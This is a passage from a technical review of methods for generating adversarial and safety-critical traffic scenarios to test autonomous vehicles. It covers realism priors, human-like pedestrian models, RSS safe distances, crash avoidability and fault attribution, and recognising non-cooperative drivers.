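A behaviour can be rare because almost nobody would do it, whatever their motive, or because few people have the motive that makes it natural. Recordings of traffic show how often a behaviour occurs, but not which of these reasons makes it rare. In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measure plausibility by how likely a scenario is under a model of the training data, and penalise unlikely ones. On the definition used here, that is closer to a measure of frequency than of plausibility.

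### Staying close to recorded driving

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, first train a model to imitate human drivers. One network drives, and a second learns to distinguish its driving from human driving. The first learns to drive in ways that the second misclassifies as human. The resulting model gives a probability distribution over acceleration and steering for each situation, which the researchers call a human driving prior.

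They then train an adversary to crash into the vehicle under test, with an extra reward for driving like the prior:

reward = adversarial reward + 0.02 × naturalness

naturalness = (25 − K) / 25, limited to between 0 and 1

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's distribution of actions is from the prior's. Naturalness is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if K is 25 or more. The table shows average rewards with and without this term on two sets of recordings.

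| | Naturalness | Adversarial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, crash reward only | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Motorway, both rewards | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Junction, crash reward only | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Junction, both rewards | 0.77 | 0.52 |

More natural driving caused fewer crashes. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the share in which the adversary hit the vehicle under test fell from 62.8 to 42.2 per cent. Hao and colleagues combine the two scores and report an overall gain of 44 per cent on the motorway and 1 per cent at the junction. But if the two scores are weighted equally, their method is 12 per cent worse than the baseline at the junction.

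The adversary also still accelerated much harder than normal simulated traffic. Its strongest acceleration fell from 10.6 to 6.3 metres per second squared, but normal traffic stayed below 2.1. A car sustaining 6.3 metres per second squared would go from 0 to 100 kilometres per hour in about 4.4 seconds.

Adaptive stress testing also keeps road users' behaviour probable. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) demonstrates this with a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. However, what counts as probable depends on the researchers' model of how people move.

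Researchers also use recordings to check scenarios after generating them. *CCFM* (2026) compares simulated and real histograms of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) for the traffic around the adversary. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one histogram would have to shift to match the other. It also counts how often vehicles leave the road.

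Such averages can miss odd choices. Chen and colleagues' pedestrian walks at a steady, brisk pace, so a histogram of her speed would look normal. Checking the order of events can reveal more. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that vehicles in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, while vehicles in scenarios from two earlier generators mostly keep accelerating. The paper's own generator, which uses real crashes as a reference, reproduces the braking. But most real crashes are accidents, and a driver who wants to hit someone has no reason to brake.

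### Changing a learned model slightly

Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, start with real traffic scenes without crashes. They use a neural network that predicts how vehicles move to choose the path of one vehicle, the adversary, and adjust the network's weights until that path leads to a collision. In one result, the adversary takes a right turn too fast and too wide and hits traffic stopped in the oncoming lane, which most people could imagine a driver doing.

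The weights θ must stay close to their trained values θ*. The search minimises the smallest distance between the adversary and its target, subject to

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ r and PPᵀ(θ − θ*) = 0

The first condition limits the total change to a radius r. The second rules out changes in the directions, stored in P, that would most quickly make the network worse at explaining its training data. To find those directions, the researchers approximate how likely the weights are given the data:

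−log p(θ | data) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

H describes how sharply a network's fit to ordinary traffic worsens as the network changes in each direction. H is far too large to calculate for a modern network, so the method estimates only its most important parts. The idea is that a network can change in some ways and still describe ordinary traffic well, so the driving it then produces should remain realistic.

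It is difficult to choose r, the limit meant to keep behavior realistic. Dyro and colleagues set it to 0.003 after adjusting it on ten scenes until each contained a collision that was not severe. Their choice therefore depended partly on how much change a crash required and partly on their visual judgment. They suggest a statistical calibration method but did not use it for their results. Even a small r does not guarantee a plausible path, because a change to the network's weights within that limit can still produce strange driving in a particular scene.

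The method produced 505 collisions, which the team sorted into eight groups by speed, angle of impact, type of crash and response time. The team tested a simple driving policy, which assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity and brakes if a collision looks close. The policy always started to brake in the four fastest groups, which contained 190 collisions. It failed to respond in 59 and 55 per cent of cases in the two slowest groups, where the adversary averaged about 2.5 metres per second and usually hit the target's side.

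Sorting the crashes showed a pattern that was not visible in the overall figure of 93 failures to respond in 505. A policy that assumes constant velocity may not detect a slow car turning into its side until very late. Starting to brake did not necessarily prevent a crash, and Dyro and colleagues do not report how many crashes the policy avoided.

### Building in errors of judgement

Another approach is to simulate why people take risks. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, use cumulative prospect theory, an account from economics of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains against losses. Their adversary drives in the next lane as an automated vehicle changes lanes in front of him. He wants to go fast and avoid a crash, but he replaces the true probability p with

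w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

If η is 1, the driver judges the risk correctly. At 0.9, he treats a 90 per cent chance as about 87 per cent, and at 0.1, he treats it as 0.3 per cent. An error this large may not describe any real driver, and the researchers did not fit η to data on drivers. They ran 1,600 tests with each of four simulated drivers.

| Driver | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for crashing | 1,392 |
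| Distorted judgement, η = 0.1 | 323 |
| Distorted judgement, η = 0.9 | 167 |
| Cautious, without distorted judgement | 168 |

The cautious driver crashed mostly because he slowed down when he could have passed safely. With η at 0.1, nearly all the crashes happened in conditions that Liu and colleagues classed as reasonable, such as when a driver might underestimate the danger. The driver who wanted to crash also hit the vehicle in most tests in what they call the "crazy zone", where he could reach it only by accelerating aggressively.

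People also have limits on what they can see and how they can move. In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2026) trained simulated pedestrians and vehicles together under similar limits. They learned to yield and to change speed smoothly, much as people did in recordings of real traffic.

### A human-like pedestrian

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (January 2026), Wang, Dogar and colleagues used a detailed model of human limits called COMMOTIONS to test and tune a vehicle. The model, which Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combines psychological theories of how a pedestrian perceives a car, decides whether to cross and moves. Each simulated person has their own settings for perception, decision-making and movement, and chance affects what they perceive and choose, so the same person may cross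 in one run and wait in the next. The model had earlier matched the outcomes of encounters between real people in linked driving and pedestrian simulators.

Wang and colleagues compared it with the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator, which walks to a destination and avoids nearby objects but does not predict the car's movement or decide when to cross. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that popular simulators mostly control road users with basic rules or by replaying recordings.

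In each run, one car approached a zebra crossing at 30 kilometres per hour, and one pedestrian started 2 metres from the kerb. The pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. The researchers tested both types of pedestrian with CARLA's simple car controller and with Autoware, running each combination 20 times at each of the four timings.

The car hit the CARLA pedestrian several times but never hit the human-like one. The human-like pedestrian responded to the size of the gap, crossing first in about 10 per cent of runs when the car was 6 seconds away and in nearly all runs when it was 18 seconds away. The CARLA pedestrian often crossed first even at 6 seconds, and the car braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared in over 80 per cent of those runs. With the human-like pedestrian, the car braked that hard in less than 20 per cent of runs at every distance.

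To search for dangerous encounters, the team then created 100 simulated people and, for each, used 60 runs of Bayesian optimisation to find the starting time that produced the closest encounter with CARLA's controller. It measured closeness by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. The team counted anything below 1.5 seconds as unsafe.

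Only eight of the 100 people had an unsafe encounter. These encounters usually happened when the car started 6 to 10 seconds away, though even then not every time. They came from an unlucky combination of person, timing and chance, and nobody lunged at the car. But the search could change only the timing, so it was limited to kinds of behaviour the model already produced.

### Tuning the car

In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance at which the car makes an emergency stop. Braking later risks a collision, and braking too early wastes time. For each of three sets of encounters, they looked for the distance that lost the least time while keeping every encounter above 1.5 seconds and avoiding hard braking.

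One set contained the eight unsafe encounters, and another contained human-like pedestrians with random timing. The third used an adversarial jaywalker from earlier research, whose rules let it dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. The researchers then tested each setting on the closest encounters found for all 100 human-like pedestrians.

| Car tuned on | Average post-encroachment time | Lowest post-encroachment time | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
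|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Unsafe human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Adversarial jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the unsafe encounters removed every case below 1.5 seconds and reduced hard braking and delay. Tuning on random encounters gave a smooth ride but left some unsafe cases. Tuning on the jaywalker also made the car safe by this measure, but Wang and colleagues consider the car over-cautious because it braked so early.

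The comparison is biased towards the human-like model, because all 100 test pedestrians came from it and the eight unsafe encounters were used for both tuning and testing. The jaywalker setting added only a fifth of a second of delay per encounter, although passengers would probably notice the hard braking. More importantly, nobody tested the settings against a person who dashes out on purpose. The car that brakes later for ordinary pedestrians might hit that person, while the over-cautious one might stop.

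Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out groups, cultural norms and eye contact, and that they tuned only one setting at a simple crossing. Their results support the narrower point that the choice of simulated pedestrian affects how a car ends up driving, even if both choices look safe.

### When realism removes malice

All these methods draw on ordinary behaviour, which contains few hostile acts. Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues (2022) note in *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that even pedestrian collisions are hard to find in collected driving data. Deliberate harassment of robotaxis is likely to be rarer still. A filter that removes unusual behaviour may therefore remove the attacks a tester is looking for.

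Data selection can make this worse. Hao and colleagues discarded runs that ended early, for instance in a crash, when gathering examples for their human driving prior. This is sensible for learning normal driving, but it leaves the prior with no examples of a driver who chooses to crash. Liu and colleagues go further and call collisions from hostile acceleration "unreasonable in real-world". The man in Denver who trapped Waymo cars with cones shows that hostile drivers exist, although he threw eggs and did not ram anyone.

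One reply is that ordinary-risk testing and security testing need different filters. An ordinary-risk test estimates how often the vehicle will cause harm in normal use, so each behaviour should count in proportion to its frequency. A security test is meant to find what a determined person could do. The tester should keep the limits of human bodies, perception and vehicles, but replace the assumption that people want what most road users want with a specific motive, and remove behaviour that would defeat that motive. Acero partly took this approach, because its adversary had to stay out of the crash and avoid blame for it.

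This answers the objection only if testers choose motives carefully, because almost any behaviour is plausible for someone. A few people do step in front of vehicles to harm themselves or to claim compensation, so even Chen and colleagues' pedestrian might have a motive, though she would hardly have the skill to maximise her momentum at the last moment. Recorded incidents and police interviews are better evidence of motives than a tester's imagination, but they reveal only attacks that people have already tried. A security test also cannot produce a failure rate without an estimate of how common the motive is, and a motive can become more common within days if a video of a successful prank spreads.

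### Stepping out to stop a robotaxi

Consider a man who steps in front of a robotaxi because he wants to see it stop, like the man who jumped in front of the Cybercab. Suppose that one in 100,000 people at the kerb has this motive, and that 60 per cent of those step out 15 metres ahead of the car. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of everyone else steps out at that distance by mistake. The overall probability is then

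0.00001 × 0.6 + 0.99999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000106

or about one in 9,400. An ordinary-risk filter that removes anything rarer than one in 1,000 would delete his step, even though it is quite likely for a person with his motive. A looser filter would keep it, but almost entirely because careless people do the same thing. It could still delete what sets him apart, such as jumping back and trying again.

As Wang and colleagues used it, COMMOTIONS simulates pedestrians who are trying to cross, so it would not produce one whose goal is to make the car stop. A security tester could keep the same limits on perception and movement but change the pedestrian's goal to stopping the car without being hit. This would rule out Chen and colleagues' pedestrian, who walks on into the car, but the simulated pedestrian could still make dangerous mistakes.

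A person might try to leave 16 metres between himself and a car that is moving at 10 metres per second and needs just over 13 metres to stop. If he misjudges the distance by 20 per cent, he leaves only 12.8 metres, and the car hits him at about 2.5 metres per second. He did not want to be hit and made an ordinary human error, so this collision belongs in a security test.

An encounter with one uncooperative pedestrian should have little influence on how the car treats everyone else. If developers tuned normal braking as though he were typical, the car might brake early for thousands of people who were only waiting to cross.

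## Whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash

A simulated person can behave plausibly and still cause a crash that no vehicle could have prevented. Before treating a crash as evidence of a defect, developers need to know whether avoiding it was physically possible, whether a competent driver would have avoided it, and who was responsible. Researchers often merge these questions, although the answers can differ.

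### One cut-in, different answers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a driver in the next lane moves in front of it at 15 metres per second and holds that speed. If the automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared from the instant the other car enters its lane, it gets 2.1 metres closer before their speeds match. If the initial gap is 4 metres, a crash is therefore physically avoidable.

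A person who takes 0.75 seconds to react gets another 3.75 metres closer before braking. They need a gap of at least 5.8 metres, and slightly more because braking force takes time to build up. Even a competent driver would crash if the gap were 4 metres. Most people would blame the driver who cut in.

If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, a competent driver would brake in time, so a crash would expose a weakness in the automated car. The other driver would still have cut in much too close, so both his driving and the software would be at fault.

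### The safe distance in RSS

To decide who was responsible, investigators need a rule for how close is too close. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which the merging rule in eRSS-RAMP extends, provides one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

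d = v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative.

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u is the speed of the car in front.
- r is the reaction time of the car behind.
- a is the hardest that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that the car behind must then apply.
- B is the hardest that the car in front might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, if it accelerates as hard as possible. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the braking distance of the car in front, which adds to the available space.

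For the cut-in, let r = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 7 m/s². The safe distance is then 15 + 0.6 + 38.5 − 16.1 = 38 metres. This is much more than 5.8 metres because RSS allows for the car in front suddenly braking to a stop.

*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) lists the five rules of RSS. Three cover rear-end collisions, reckless cut-ins and right of way. The other two require drivers to take care where visibility is limited and to avoid an accident if they can without causing another. The table applies these rules to the cut-in, counting it as reckless if it leaves a gap of less than 38 metres.

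| Gap | Can braking physically prevent a crash? | Would a competent driver prevent it? | If they crash, who broke an RSS rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | No | No | The driver who cut in |
| 4 metres | Yes | No | The driver who cut in |
| 10 metres | Yes | Yes | Both |
| 50 metres | Yes | Yes | The automated car |

These verdicts depend on the values assumed. If b, which sets how hard the car behind must brake, is 4 instead of 6, the safe distance rises to 57 metres, and the driver who left 50 metres also counts as having cut in recklessly.

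### The careful and competent driver

UN Regulation 157 uses a careful and competent driver as the standard of comparison for automated lane-keeping systems, as Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They represent this driver with a computer model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which they say the regulation prescribes. The model is called "fuzzy" because it grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classing each moment as safe or unsafe.

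In their implementation, the model driver responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. He checks whether a slower car ahead is moving sideways into his path and will get there before he has passed it. If not, he does not brake.
2. He calculates a precautionary score P, which measures whether he could stop if the other car braked at 7 metres per second squared. It is 0 if comfortable braking would be enough and 1 if even his hardest braking would not.
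3. He calculates a critical score C in a similar way, but for the danger of a collision if both cars continue as they are.
4. He chooses how hard to brake. If C is above 0, he brakes at 4 + 2C metres per second squared. Otherwise he brakes at 4P.

He begins to brake 0.75 seconds later. His braking builds up at a limited rate, to at most 6 metres per second squared.

In the example, C is 0 at a gap of 10 metres, because comfortable braking is enough if the other car keeps its speed. But P is 1, because the driver could not stop in time if that car braked hard, so he brakes at 4 metres per second squared and avoids a crash. C rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks from 6.9 to 5.8 metres. At a gap of 4 metres, he hits the other car even though he brakes as hard as he can.

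An automated system could outperform the model driver. It could avoid the crash at 4 metres if it began to brake within a tenth of a second. A developer who fixes only the crashes that the model driver would have avoided will not look for that improvement.

The model is also limited to braking, with no steering, and Xiao and colleagues restrict their claims to conflicts that braking can resolve. They did not design it for a pedestrian who steps off a kerb.

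### A test based on stopping distance

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simpler test that leaves out the driver altogether. Their search tool uses one language model to write scenarios in which two cars move around the vehicle under test. A more capable model gives new instructions when the search stops improving. To judge whether a crash was avoidable, the researchers sample the vehicle's state during the last two seconds before impact. They call the crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the vehicle has at least 5 metres of space to one side or the clear distance ahead is greater than

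d = v² / (2a) + 1.5

Here v is the vehicle's speed, a is an assumed maximum braking of 6.5 metres per second squared, and 1.5 metres is a safety margin.

The formula leaves out reaction time. At 10 metres per second, d is 100/13 + 1.5, or about 9.2 metres, so a crash with a person who appears 12 metres ahead seems avoidable. But if the vehicle takes half a second to respond, it travels another 5 metres first and needs about 14.2 metres, which makes the crash unavoidable.

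Even when a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle's response can change the speed of impact. A vehicle that reacts after half a second and brakes fully hits the person at about 3 metres per second, while one that never brakes hits her at 10. A developer who discarded both crashes as unavoidable would miss a serious defect in the vehicle that never braked.

The words "at any sampled moment" cause a different problem. Suppose the person steps out only 7 metres ahead. The vehicle reaches her in 0.7 seconds if it does not brake. Even if it reacts instantly, it cannot stop in time, because braking takes about 7.7 metres. But the test covers the last two seconds, including the 1.3 seconds before she appeared. The road ahead was clear then, so the crash counts as avoidable under the definition as written.

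The same applies to a cut-in, because the lane ahead may be clear until the other car enters it. The condition about space to the side has a similar flaw, since a vehicle can have 5 metres free beside it a tenth of a second before impact but no time to move into it. Ghazal and colleagues do not discuss these cases. They tested only vehicles on a highway-style map and describe the result as "weak evidence" that a crash exposes a correctable weakness.

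A stricter test would start when the person first becomes visible and include the vehicle's reaction time. It would call a crash avoidable by braking if the distance at that moment exceeded

v × r + v² / (2a) + 1.5

### Searching for a way out

A stopping-distance formula does not show whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash by steering. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) uses a search that does. The search starts half a second before the collision and calculates every position the vehicle could reach within its steering and acceleration limits. It discards positions that are off the road or in collision with another vehicle, then repeats the calculation from those that remain. If no safe path exists, the search restarts from half a second earlier.

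Developers can work out how early a vehicle had to act by finding the last moment from which a safe path existed. In one set of 630 simulations with attacking cars, 208 ended in a crash. Ghodsi and colleagues report that an ideal vehicle acting about two seconds beforehand could have avoided more than 90 per cent of the crashes their method generated.

The method fixes the paths of all other road users, so it chooses the ideal vehicle's escape using their exact future positions. A real vehicle two seconds before a crash may detect only a car in the next lane, with no sign that its driver is about to swerve. The method might also choose an escape that avoids the attacker's recorded path but would fail if the attacker changed course to follow.

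### The feasible region in FREA

The methods so far judge a crash after it happens. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) instead uses avoidability to limit the adversary while it learns to attack. It defines the largest feasible region as the set of states from which some way of driving can keep the vehicle safe. A state includes the positions and speeds of the vehicle and nearby traffic.

To define the region, they use a function h, which is −1 when every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance and positive when one comes closer. The value of a state s is

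V(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(sₜ)]

where π is a way of driving and sₜ is the state at time t. For each way of driving, the inner part finds the worst moment that follows, and the outer part chooses the way of driving with the least bad worst moment. If V(s) is zero or less, the vehicle can still stay safe and the state is in the feasible region. If V(s) is positive, every choice eventually brings another vehicle too close.

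Nobody can try every way of driving in a simulation, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate V. They use recordings from several driving algorithms, because recordings from just one would show only which crashes that algorithm could avoid.

The adversary's objective then depends on whether the vehicle's current and next states are both in the feasible region. If they are, the adversary tries to reach a point where its path will conflict with the vehicle's. If either state is outside the region, the adversary tries to reduce the danger. It therefore learns to create conflicts that the vehicle can still avoid.

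Chen and colleagues compared FREA with three other adversaries at simulated junctions. KING and PPO do not account for feasibility, while FPPO-RS receives a fixed penalty when the vehicle leaves the feasible region. The infeasible ratio measures how much the vehicle was outside that region.

| Adversary | Crashes, first town | Infeasible ratio, first town | Crashes, second town | Infeasible ratio, second town |
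|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PPO | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| FPPO-RS | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

FREA caused far fewer crashes, and its crashes were the least severe. Most of its difficult encounters ended as near misses. But its infeasible ratio remained close to 30 per cent in both towns, so FREA strongly discourages infeasible scenarios but does not rule them out. Leaving the feasible region did not make a crash certain, partly because h becomes positive when vehicles get too close, before they touch.

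The estimate of the region is unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that it changed with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to having too little data. They also found that the adversary tended to break traffic rules. If such an adversary hits the vehicle, the vehicle may have been able to avoid the crash even though the adversary was entirely to blame.

### Rewarding the adversary when the vehicle is at fault

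Zhang and colleagues test a simulated car that has learned to drive on a three-lane motorway, with a short-range safety check on its decisions. They add one attacker, which earns a positive reward if the tested car is at fault in a crash with the attacker or another car.

The researchers assign fault by position just before impact:

- If neither car is crossing a lane line, the car behind is at fault.
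- If one car is changing lanes and hits a car in the lane it is entering, the car changing lanes is at fault.
- If two cars move into the same lane from opposite sides, they share the fault, but the car coming from the left bears most of it. This follows Chinese traffic law.

They also check whether the car at fault tried to prevent the crash by braking hard or abandoning its lane change. In the first two cases, the attacker earns 1 if the vehicle is at fault and didn't try, and 0.5 if it did. If the other car is at fault, the attacker loses 1 or 0.5.

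The researchers ran a million simulations with and without the attacker at each of three traffic densities. In the lightest traffic, with ten other cars, the vehicle was at fault in 51 crashes without the attacker and 1,172 with the attacker. Of these crashes, the number in which the vehicle made no effort to avoid the collision rose from 0 to 821. The apparently safe driving policy therefore had weaknesses that ordinary simulated traffic rarely exposed.

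The totals above exclude another 657 crashes. The researchers discuss these among the crashes for which the vehicle was responsible, but by their own definition the other car was at fault in all of them.

A vehicle can also be at fault for a crash when it can no longer avoid having one. In one example, the vehicle's only options appeared to be hitting the car in front or being hit from behind. It hit the car in front, which made it responsible under the rules. The researchers point out that the vehicle's reward treated both outcomes as equally bad, so the reward did not favor the one in which another driver would be at fault.

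### How CARS selects and controls an adversary

CARS, the method from Xiao and colleagues' 2026 paper, combines an adversarial search with the careful and competent driver. It aims to generate crashes that the vehicle under test fails to avoid but this driver would have avoided.

Every tenth of a second, CARS scores each nearby vehicle as a possible adversary. A classifier estimates the probability from 13 measurements, including distance, relative speed, time to collision and whether the vehicle has been getting closer. A vehicle becomes the adversary after ranking first for five steps in a row. This delay stops a momentary change from switching control. In validation tests, the vehicle that the researchers had labelled as the adversary ranked first 83 per cent of the time and in the top three 97.8 per cent of the time. The adversary changed during 12 to 16 per cent of runs.

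A diffusion model then generates the adversary's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. At each step it combines eight probability distributions, which lets it represent several manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes. A model with one distribution may average these manoeuvres into a movement no driver would make.

The researchers train this model on recorded traffic, then adjust it with reinforcement learning. The adversary receives rewards for getting closer to the vehicle, both along the road and sideways, and a bonus for a collision. A time penalty favors faster action.

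Although Xiao and colleagues say that CARS optimises for crashes attributable to the vehicle, the reward they describe has no term for attribution. The collision bonus is the same whether or not a competent driver could have avoided the crash. The high attribution rates must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the gentler driving that the model learns from recorded traffic. The adversary's hardest acceleration or braking in each run averaged only 2.3 metres per second squared.

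### How CARS attributes a crash

CARS determines attribution by replaying the encounter. The adversary repeats exactly the same movements and the vehicle follows the same path, but the careful and competent driver now controls its braking. The crash counts as attributable to the vehicle if

crash with the vehicle's own software = 1 and crash with the reference driver = 0

Xiao and colleagues repeat the test with a Japanese model of a competent driver and with a driver based on RSS. They also apply all three to crashes from other generators. STRIVE and SafeSim use learned models of traffic, while Bezier-CAT steers the adversary along a curve that intercepts the vehicle. The table also includes a version of CARS with one probability distribution instead of eight. The last column gives the average share of time the adversary exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration.

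| Generator | UN model driver avoids the crash | Japanese model driver avoids it | RSS driver avoids it | Adversary exceeds limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS, one distribution | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

CARS does much better than the other generators by this measure, and its adversary almost always moves within the limits. The comparison with SafeSim is less certain because SafeSim produced few crashes. The UN model driver avoided 13 of them, which implies a total of about 29, compared with 408 for CARS.

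All three reference drivers avoided 73.8 per cent of the CARS crashes, and none avoided 2.2 per cent. For the other 24 per cent, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the choice of reference driver. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting these disagreements instead of hiding them in a single failure rate.

The results also depend on the kind of road. These crashes come from scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. When the researchers used the same adversary without retraining it, the UN model driver avoided 76.4 per cent of crashes on Chinese motorways and 57.5 per cent at a German roundabout. A driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash when another car approaches from the side.

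Because the reference driver never steers, Xiao and colleagues describe 88.7 per cent as a lower bound on the share of crashes that were avoidable. That is correct if the adversary's path stays fixed, but a real adversary can react. If the reference driver brakes and the adversary passes in front, the replay records an avoided crash, even though a person who wanted a collision might have braked too.

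The vehicle under test was also controlled by a research planner. Of the crashes that the UN model driver avoided, 36 per cent involved a danger rated "easy", meaning that a comfortable response is enough. A planner that fails in these cases is probably much weaker than the software in a commercial robotaxi, so the attribution rate may be lower for a better system. Replacing the planner with two others barely changed the result, but those were research planners too.

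When CARS attributes a crash to the automated car, a developer learns that a competent driver would have avoided it. This does not settle who was responsible, because the replay leaves out right of way and whether the adversary cut in recklessly. In the cut-in with a gap of 10 metres, CARS would attribute the crash to the automated car, although the other driver also broke the rules.

### Mistakes made before the emergency

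Discarding crashes that were unavoidable once the hazard appeared can hide an earlier mistake by the vehicle. Suppose an automated vehicle passes a parked van at 10 metres per second and a person steps out from behind it, 8 metres ahead. With a half-second reaction and the same braking and margin as before, the vehicle needs 14.2 metres to stop. At 6.5 metres per second, it would have needed exactly 8 metres: 3.25 to react, 3.25 to brake and 1.5 as a margin. The vehicle could have slowed down earlier because it could see the van long before the person appeared, and RSS requires care where visibility is limited.

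A CARS replay would miss this kind of mistake because its reference driver starts at the vehicle's own speed and slows down only after another vehicle becomes a threat. Zhang and colleagues leave out the RSS rule on visibility because it did not apply to their motorway.

FREA could make the test easier for a vehicle that drives too fast. The feasible region shrinks as the vehicle speeds up, so speeding can put the vehicle outside the region, where the adversary acts to reduce the danger.

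Ghazal and colleagues' results suggest that speed can greatly affect which crashes count as avoidable. They tested the vehicle at target speeds of 60 and 48 miles per hour. By their formula, it needs about 57 metres to stop from 60 and about 37 metres from 48. They also tested ChatScene, which uses a language model to build scenarios from descriptions, and PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm.

| Search method | Avoidable crashes at 60 mph | Avoidable crashes at 48 mph |
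|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |

When the vehicle drove a fifth slower, the share of crashes classed as avoidable rose to more than half for two of the three methods. A developer who kept only avoidable crashes would have discarded most of those from the faster tests, although driving more slowly might have prevented some of them. Speed cannot fully explain the change, because PAFOT's share hardly changed and each search found different crashes at each speed.

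Separating unavoidable crashes from the rest is still useful. To stop within 8 metres, the vehicle, travelling at 10 metres per second, would have to brake fully within about 0.03 seconds of the person appearing, and a developer who tried to fix that response would waste time or make the vehicle overcautious. But discarding these crashes without checking what happened earlier could hide a fault in the vehicle's approach. A developer could restart each one from the moment the van came into view, with a reference driver free to choose its own speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the vehicle's approach was at fault even if its emergency braking was perfect.

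Starting the test further back does not solve everything, because almost any crash is avoidable if the test starts early enough for the vehicle to have taken another street. Slowing down also has limits. If a person might step out 2 metres ahead, the vehicle would have to pass every van at less than 0.9 metres per second, slower than walking pace. The reference driver must therefore accept some risk, and somebody has to decide how much. The model of the careful and competent driver that Xiao and colleagues use can't set that level, since it describes only how hard to brake for a car already in view.

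### Fault without a motive

Whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash depends on distances, speeds and reaction times. A car needs the same distance to stop whether the person who steps out 12 metres ahead is a child chasing a ball or a man trying to make it stop. Testing whether the crash was avoidable therefore cannot show whether the person meant to cause it.

Responsibility is also a poor guide to which of the five classes of behaviour a person belongs to. A driver who cuts in recklessly may be exploiting the autonomous car's caution or may not have seen the car. The term "attribution" can be confusing here, because *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2026) uses it for identifying which simulated vehicle triggers the main conflict, not for judging whether the vehicle under test should have avoided the crash.

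A person can also cause a crash on purpose and leave the automated vehicle at fault. Suppose a driver hoping for compensation brakes hard in front of an automated car that is following too closely, and the car hits him. The car has broken the RSS rule on distance, whatever he intended. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker to do something similar by rewarding it when the vehicle crashed and was at fault. A record of who broke the rules would therefore identify the vehicle, not the attacker trained to make it fail.

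## Recognising non-cooperation and responding to it

An automated vehicle trying to merge has only a second or two to judge whether the driver beside it will make room, usually from that driver's movements alone. Its response should therefore do little harm if the judgement is wrong.

### Updating the belief that a driver will yield

Bayesian updating is one standard way to recognise a non-cooperative driver. The vehicle starts with a probability that the other driver is cooperative. Each time it observes the driver's behaviour, it compares how likely that behaviour would be from a cooperative driver and from a non-cooperative one, then adjusts the probability.

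The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose 90 per cent of drivers are cooperative. The automated car signals, and the driver beside it does not slow down. A cooperative driver would fail to slow with probability 0.2, perhaps because she needs a moment to notice, and a non-cooperative driver with probability 0.9. The new probability that she is cooperative is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 0.67

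If she fails to slow a second time, the car repeats the calculation starting from 0.67 and gets about 0.31.

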